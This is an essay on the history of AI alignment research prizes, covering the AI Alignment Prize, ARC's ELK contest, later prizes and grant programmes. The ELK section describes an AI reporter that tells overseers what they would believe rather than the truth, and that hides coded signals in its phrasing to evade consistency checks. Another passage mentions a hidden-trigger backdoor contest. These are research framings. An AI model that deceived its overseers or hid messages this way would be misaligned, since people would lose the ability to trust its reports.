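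The organisers' statements partly supported the commenter. In the same post, the organisers thanked the losing entrants and told them their participation was "the whole point", because the only way to make progress on alignment is to work on it. The organisers had also asked for both more and better work in their first announcement.

Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply, started from his long-term goal of a field where good work is consistently funded. He argued that paying only for additional work would save money only by leaving it with him instead of a researcher working on alignment. He also thought the dynamics would be bad, even if he excluded only work that would obviously have been done anyway. Every winner would need to make it look as if the prize might have made a difference, so it would become very hard for anyone to find out whether it had. He already wished there were less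 implicit pressure of this kind.

If the judges pay only researchers who would not have written their papers without a prize, those who would have written them anyway have a reason to pretend otherwise, or to leave a paper unfinished until a prize opens. The judges cannot tell which researchers needed the prize, and the people most committed to the field lose the most by answering honestly.

One commenter agreed that pressure to show a counterfactual effect harms motivation. Another argued for rewarding output in general, and compared this to training forecasters. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Suppose it rains on half the days in a certain town. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated,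 because it always rains after a forecast of 90%, but is much more informative. The *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, reflects this:

first forecaster: ln 0.5 = −0.69 per day

second forecaster: ln 0.9 = −0.11 per day

A higher score is better, so the second forecaster wins. The calibration error is still useful because it shows that bolder forecasts would score higher. On this view, a funder should likewise aim for as much good research as possible, and use signs that the money is changing nothing as clues to how to do better.

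The comparison with forecasting is helpful but incomplete, because a forecaster loses nothing by scoring well on an easy forecast, while a funder who pays for work that would have been done anyway has less money for other work.

Another commenter pointed out that the prize was also meant to make alignment research more prestigious. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the money motivated the winners, but people have to trust that the judges are choosing the most useful work. A commenter with a more moderate view said that an ideal prize would select for both usefulness and counterfactual effect, and thought it worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to do that without strange side effects. Failing that, this commenter favored simply rewarding quality. The person who had complained agreed that it was difficult, but considered this paper a clear case.

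A rule against work that clearly would have existed without the prize would probably have excluded more than one paper. Oesterheld won in the first round for work on a question he had already written about in September 2017, before the prize existed. In the second round, another entrant asked about submitting a book chapter that was already online as a preprint and awaiting publication. Many entrants wrote about AI regularly and submitted work they already had.

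The replies are a good argument against testing whether entrants would have done the work anyway, but they aren't evidence that the award to Everitt and Hutter led to any new work. The award may have improved their paper slightly, because a reader left detailed notes under the results. Christiano hoped for a larger effect through researchers' expectations, but those take time to change, and the organisers closed the prize nine months after the award.

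### Who received the money

Fourteen people shared the 17 awards.

| Winner | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | 3 | $16,500, including $7,500 shared with Demski |
| Kosoy | 3 | $11,500 |
| Turner | 2 | $10,000 |
| Everitt and Hutter | 1, shared | $5,000 |
| Armstrong | 1 | $3,000 |
| Carey, Dai | 1 each | $2,500 each |
| Baumann, Maxwell, Mennen, Oesterheld | 1 each | $2,000 each |
| Zhu | 1 | $1,000 |

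Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 total. MIRI's three winners, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Demski, received $28,000, nearly half the total. Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, whom the organisers listed as unaffiliated, received $5,000 between them.

These figures would be unsurprising for a prize that rewards the best work, since a few people usually produce much of it, but they look worse for a prize meant to get new people to write. One critic of the closing notice thought that, after the first round, the prize had offered money for the best alignment writing of the past few months instead of funding research that otherwise would not happen. The concentration of awards supports this description, but Garrabrant and Kosoy are also the two winners who said the prize had changed what they wrote. Their MIRI salaries paid for their time but did not determine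 whether they would finish a particular blog post.

The commenter who worked on LessWrong went further, believing that every winner had the time or money to focus on alignment. Turner was an exception. He had developed whitelisting in his spare time, and in January 2019 he still had no research funding during the school year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant.

The commenter then asked whether whitelisting had been the top idea in Turner's mind. It had been, on and off, for a few months. He called it his secret research, and thought about it on his two daily walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. He had the core idea within an hour of starting to think about a well-known list of AI safety problems. The second winning post took him about 13 hours: five to find the solution, much of that on a flight to Portland, three to formalise it and five to make it presentable.

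Turner estimated that he worked five to ten hours a week for "a few months". If that means 13 weeks, he spent between 78 and 143 hours on the two posts, and his $2,500 award paid between $17 and $32 an hour, compared with roughly $60 for full-time work on one of Christiano's grants. So a newcomer with other commitments could win, but only by giving the problem much of his free attention for months at a fairly low rate of pay.

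The money probably did not prompt Turner to start this work. He developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. His second post responded to Demski's criticism of clinginess. Turner thought at the time that solving this problem would be an extremely productive use of a whole summer. He published the solution on the last day of the round, so the prize may have hurried him, but he had good reasons to work on it anyway.

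LessWrong's staff later had the same difficulty with their own prizes. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* observes that many of the best authors already work full time for organisations that give them time to write, so a prize is more like a nice bonus, and it is unclear how rewarding it is. But each year there are also some new top authors whom nobody pays to write.

### What readers thought of the winners later

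From late 2019, LessWrong asked its established users to vote on the best posts of 2018. This provides a rough check on the judges' choices, because readers had had at least a year to find out which ideas were useful. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of the 430 eligible users took part in the vote, which covered 75 posts. Each voter had 500 points, and the points required rose faster than the strength of the vote. One voter used 465 points to give a single post a score of −30.

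"Embedded Agents", the opening post of Demski and Garrabrant's winning series, came first. "Robustness to Scale", from Garrabrant's second-round entry, tied for 15th and was among the ten highest-placed posts about AI. Prize winners wrote at least five of those ten: these two, two others by Demski, and Zhu's explanation of Christiano's research agenda.

The judges had therefore picked the community's eventual favourite within about three months of its publication, and had rewarded several of the community's best-regarded authors. But the Review is not an independent test, because its voters came from the forum where the prize ran and some presumably knew which posts had won.

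The results were also noisy. A typical post had 17 votes, and two or three people voting differently could move it about ten places, although the posts at the very top were unlikely to have ended up much lower. One commenter who had helped design the process worried that people had ranked posts by their authors' prestige. The clearest sign was a post with a score of −140, which the commenter thought reflected the author's unpopularity, since its argument seemed basically true. If reputation could lower a post's score, it could probably raise one too, which may have helped Garrabrant and Demski, who were well-known researchers.

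Much of the prize-winning work was outside the vote or badly suited to it. The first-round winners had published in 2017, and Everitt and Hutter had written a paper, not a LessWrong post. *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* suggested that alignment posts with no lessons for human reasoning did not need to be reviewed. The absence of Kosoy's essay from the top posts is therefore weak evidence about its value.

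Turner's work had a mixed reception. He presented attainable utility preservation in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018), a different post from the one that won the award. One reviewer leaned against including *Towards a New Impact Measure* in a collection of the year's best writing, and thought Turner's own review of it was also negative. But the reviewer also wrote that Turner's work in general had taken impact measures far beyond what had seemed possible, and called this a lesson in being less confident.

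The Review measures a post's quality, which is a poor guide to whether it would have existed without the prize. "Embedded Agents" did best in the vote, but MIRI employed both authors, and neither credited the prize for it in the comments. The strongest testimony that the prize led to new work concerns "Goodhart Taxonomy", which was too early for the vote, and Kosoy's essay, which did not reach the top. "Robustness to Scale" is the best candidate for a post that was both highly rated and partly due to the prize, because Garrabrant wrote it soon after the post that he said had started him writing in public.

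### The winners who were starting out

Turner, Carey and Oesterheld were early in their research careers when they won, and all three stayed in the field. Turner completed a thesis on AI safety in 2022 and Carey completed one in 2024. Oesterheld was still extending his work on safe Pareto improvements in November 2026.

All three were already working in the field before they won. Carey had a grant from Christiano, Oesterheld worked at FRI, and Turner had applied to a leading alignment group with the work that later won his first award. The judges may have been good at recognising people who were going to succeed anyway. If the prize did have much to do with their later results, those results are good for awards of between $2,000 and $10,000 per person.

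Of the winners, Turner is the one to whom the money could most easily have mattered. His two awards totalled $10,000, a month's full-time pay at the rate of Christiano's grants, and he was teaching to support himself at the time. In the comments he described in detail how he came to do the work, but did not say whether the prize helped keep him in the field. The best comparison would be with newcomers who narrowly missed an award, but outsiders cannot identify them because the organisers never published a shortlist.

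## Later alignment prizes and the same design problems

Christiano returned to prizes three years after the AI Alignment Prize ended. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded and where he and Mark Xu were the only staff, ran a contest on the problem they were working on. The earlier prize had been open to novel ideas about any part of alignment, but ARC's contest was limited to *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of how to train an AI system to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer and people may not.

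### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. The developers add a *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple cases where people know the truth. Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor knows, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, but the human simulator says it is safe. People cannot correct the human simulator's answer, because they would give it themselves. Entrants had to find a training method that produces the direct translator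 even if the human simulator is simpler and faster.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample it had already listed. A counterexample describes a possible world or AI for which the proposed method would fail. ARC also offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea it had not considered. It could post new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries also had to survive.

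One line of attack shows how this worked:

1. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the camera shows the real diamond or a picture, so several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state like dice, to pick a random story that fits the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.
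2. Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, since random stories should be less useful. The reporter could then hide a code in its phrasing, for instance by choosing between "yes" and "yes, it is". ARC again gave honourable mentions.
3. Some entrants limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. To defeat this, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that the video leaves open, such as whether anyone is tampering with the camera. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes.

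Another winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. For example, suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second at the first attempt, half a second at the next, and so on. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has hardly changed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the counterexample of a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Sam Marks, the only winner listed for this approach, received $20,000, the largest award in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

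### What the ELK contest changed

The contest drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,390 per entry, compared with at most $375 in the AI Alignment Prize's first round. ARC also described the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries, and gave counterexamples to each. Many losing entrants could therefore find out why their idea had failed, which in 2018 had required a private email.

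The judging was still subjective, even though the question was precise. The Alignment Research Center admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct its mistakes. It warned that losing was weak evidence about a proposal's value.

The contest also produced few new ideas for its size. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and nobody won the full $50,000. ARC had been willing to pay for familiar ideas because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Beginners could meet this standard much more easily than the 2017 rules' requirement of novelty.

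Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy executive on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people to hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. But Karnofsky called the problem "pretty vaguely defined" and expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He also entered and would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible.

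ARC invited "dumb" questions and received many. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one winner wrote that they had been on LessWrong for about a month and that the award made them want to try harder. Another participant later recalled weekend retreats about ELK, and a friend who came to Berkeley to work on it and went on to do safety research at Anthropic. Established researchers also won, including Demski, Krakovna and presumably the same John Maxwell who had won in 2018, but 32 prizes left more room for others than two or four would have.

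It is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the precise question, since ARC also paid far more, and interest in alignment had grown by 2022. Soon afterwards, the AI Alignment Awards did fairly well with less precise questions. The contest offered $100,000 for work on corrigibility and on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Its organisers required no previous experience, called their questions "very open-ended", and were unsure how useful the contest would be. They also offered awards for defining the problems more concretely. The contest received 118 entries and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. At least one winner, Thane Ruthenis, had also won a prize from ARC.

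### One entry for $50,000

In September 2022, ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Nearly every feature addressed a complaint about the AI Alignment Prize. The new prize was almost seven times the earlier one's largest award. Entrants had more than a year, which one reader welcomed because other contests had closed before they could take part. The announcement listed eight topics to choose from, such as learning in environments with traps. Entries had to contribute either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties, and the announcement gave examples of earlier results that would have qualified.

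The judging was also more formal. A panel would score up to three finalists, with each member giving 0 to 4 points, and a winner would need at least 12 points out of a possible 16. The winner might also get a research job at ALTER, and the main reason for the prize was to find people who could do such work.

ALTER received exactly one submission, judged it insufficient, and gave no award.

The most likely explanation is that very few people could do the work. Kosoy's theory is hard to learn, and a reader of the announcement regretted being "far from good enough" to contribute. ALTER promised no mentoring because it wanted researchers who needed little guidance. It also excluded anyone it employed or supported, which spared newcomers from competing with its staff but probably ruled out some of the few people who already knew the theory. Entrants had to master a branch of mathematics before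 they could earn anything from the prize, whereas an ELK entrant could propose an idea after reading one long report.

### The price of an hour of research

Some funders were meanwhile considering much larger prizes. In the brief 2022 investigation described earlier, Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much research a prize of up to $1 billion would buy. It started from the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems since 2000. People had spent a million hours on one of these problems, P versus NP, according to an existing estimate. The investigator multiplied this by seven and guessed what fraction of the 7 million hours an alignment prize would attract.

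In the middle scenario the fraction was 1/40, or 175,000 hours. In a very successful one, to which the investigator gave a 5% chance, it was 1/4, or 1.75 million hours. Dividing the prize by the hours gives the cost of an hour:

| Scenario | $1 billion prize | $100 million prize, same hours | $100 million prize, 80% of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| Very successful | $570 | $57 | $71 |

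Christiano's 2017 grants paid roughly $60 per hour of full-time work, so only the most optimistic figures are comparable. The investigator estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000, and the middle scenario would have added about 5% to that total.

The investigator had no other experience with prizes and expected mistakes. Later feedback made the idea look slightly worse, mainly because the Millennium Prizes benefit from their prestige among mathematicians. On these figures, the prizes bought 7 million hours for $7 million, or $1 an hour, so money can hardly have been the main attraction. The calculation also divides the whole prize by the hours, although a funder would normally keep the money if nobody solved the problem. The investigator thought an unsolved problem could damage the reputation of a young field.

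In hindsight, the investigator would rather have started from existing alignment prizes, such as ARC's contest. If an average entry took 20 hours, which is only a guess, ARC paid roughly $70 an hour, close to the rate for Christiano's grants. But entrants would mostly have spent those hours learning about a problem, and the price of solving one could be very different.

Rethink Priorities concluded that the main thing missing was a question worth the prize money. A good question would have the support of nearly all alignment researchers, appeal to the outsiders it was meant to attract, and hold up to a sceptic's criticism. Entrants would also need to know what counted as success, rather than having to satisfy five alignment researchers. The investigator therefore favoured engineering tasks, where a solution either works or doesn't, over theory and philosophy. Limiting the AI Alignment Prize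 to such tasks would have excluded nearly all the work that won it.

### The argument in 2026

Delaney thought in July 2026 that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution, and publicity is welcome. Devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones fit well because a buyer can specify and test them. Alignment science does not fit well, and Delaney was pessimistic about describing a solution to even a narrow part of the problem in enough detail for a technical prize.

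That left more subjective options. One was a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable only if a diverse panel became highly certain that somebody had solved alignment. Delaney did not favour a single prize at the end, because progress is likely to come in small steps. Another option was a regular award for the best alignment paper, perhaps limited to researchers outside the leading AI companies, because cash would motivate them more. This would partly address the complaint about well-paid competitors, but it would take up experts' time, the constraint that the AI Alignment Prize's organisers had mentioned when they ended it.

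Parts of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, are easier to judge. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a trigger they had hidden in a publicly available model. Anyone who finds the trigger can demonstrate it. However, Delaney warned that interpretability may change direction so quickly that a prize for a particular approach is much less relevant a year later.

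Delaney also argued that a funder whose investments are growing fast should pay later. If money doubles in a year, a $1 million grant today costs as much as a $2 million prize next year. One reader pointed out that waiting helps only if the funder can earn a higher return than the researcher. A researcher who can also double their money will value the two payments equally.

Commenters replying to Delaney returned to Slepnev's concern about prestige. One of them, Austin, thought that advocates of prizes overestimate the importance of a large sum and underestimate the work of finding entrants, which includes publicity, approaching people individually, making it easy to take part, and giving fast feedback. Austin had become less enthusiastic about essay prizes, and thought the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had found good writers while Open Philanthropy's much better-paid contests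 had disappointing results. Austin preferred an annual "Nobel prize" for AI safety with a trusted panel, in which prestige would be the main reward. Chris Leong replied that money can help to create prestige. Slepnev had seen no easy way to do that, and $60,000 over 14 months had not been enough to create it.

The 2026 essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* was more hopeful about specifying what funders want. It proposed spending a few million dollars on this before offering billions in prizes. Experts would divide play money among possible goals to show how much they valued each, and lawyers and economists would work out the rules. As a warning, the essay described an XPRIZE competition whose organisers changed the rules halfway through. Several finalists then met the published criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody received the grand prize.

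The first step would be a contest for ideas about what to reward. The author cites one run by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which cost about $100,000 and brought in 150 good submissions. This appears to be one of the contests that disappointed Austin. Both assessments may be right, since a funder can be satisfied with a contest that an outsider considers poor value.

A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* objected that many technical alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that where one exists, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem. The author replied that AI systems do best when each small improvement gives a clear signal, and worst when the goal is explicit but nobody knows how to reach it. Prizes would remain useful for problems where the path is unknown. There will likely be fewer of these as AI systems improve, so a specification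 that takes years to write could be obsolete before anyone offers the prize.

### A contest with a score

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to a question with a measurable answer. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in later rounds for better ways to predict the average activity of the neurons in a network with random weights. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average. Entrants had to use the weights to predict more accurately with a comparable amount of computation.

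A single neuron shows why this should be possible. Suppose it receives a random number from a standard normal distribution and outputs that number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Estimating its average output from 100 inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06, and halving that error takes 400 inputs. Someone who knows the neuron's rule can calculate the exact average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, without running it. In a network with many layers, the inputs to later neurons follow much more complicated distributions, and no such simple formula is available. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, described random networks as a manageable first case, with trained networks as the ultimate goal.

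A computer scored the entries by their error. Teams could submit up to 50 a day until 19 September 2026, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, and the final ranking used a new private test. With automatic scoring, giving feedback takes very little effort, and beginners' programs are scored the same way as professors'.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could score each entry's error exactly, but a low error was only a proxy for what it wanted, which was a better understanding of networks. A team could reduce its error by adjusting constants or having a language model optimise the code until nobody could follow it. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that, in ARC's subjective judgement, most improved understanding.

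### Paying before the work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chose grants for its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 and attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports 60 grants in the first round and £27 million in total funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The total is several hundred times what the AI Alignment Prize paid out. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing resources and regular advice from the institute's experts.

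About 7% of applicants received a grant, a smaller share than won ARC's prize, but the others lost only the time they spent applying. The assessors first judged every proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The judging was still subjective, and in one respect harder, because the reviewers had to assess work that nobody had done yet.

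The Alignment Project reached established researchers in other fields, which small prizes had rarely done. Its grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of training easier to predict. The AI Alignment Prize was much easier to enter for amateurs working in their spare time. The grants date only from February 2026, so it is too early to compare the research they produce with the work that won prizes.

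Backing from a large institution doesn't guarantee that a programme will continue either. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants and mentioned a second round, which the UK AI Security Institute expected to open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.
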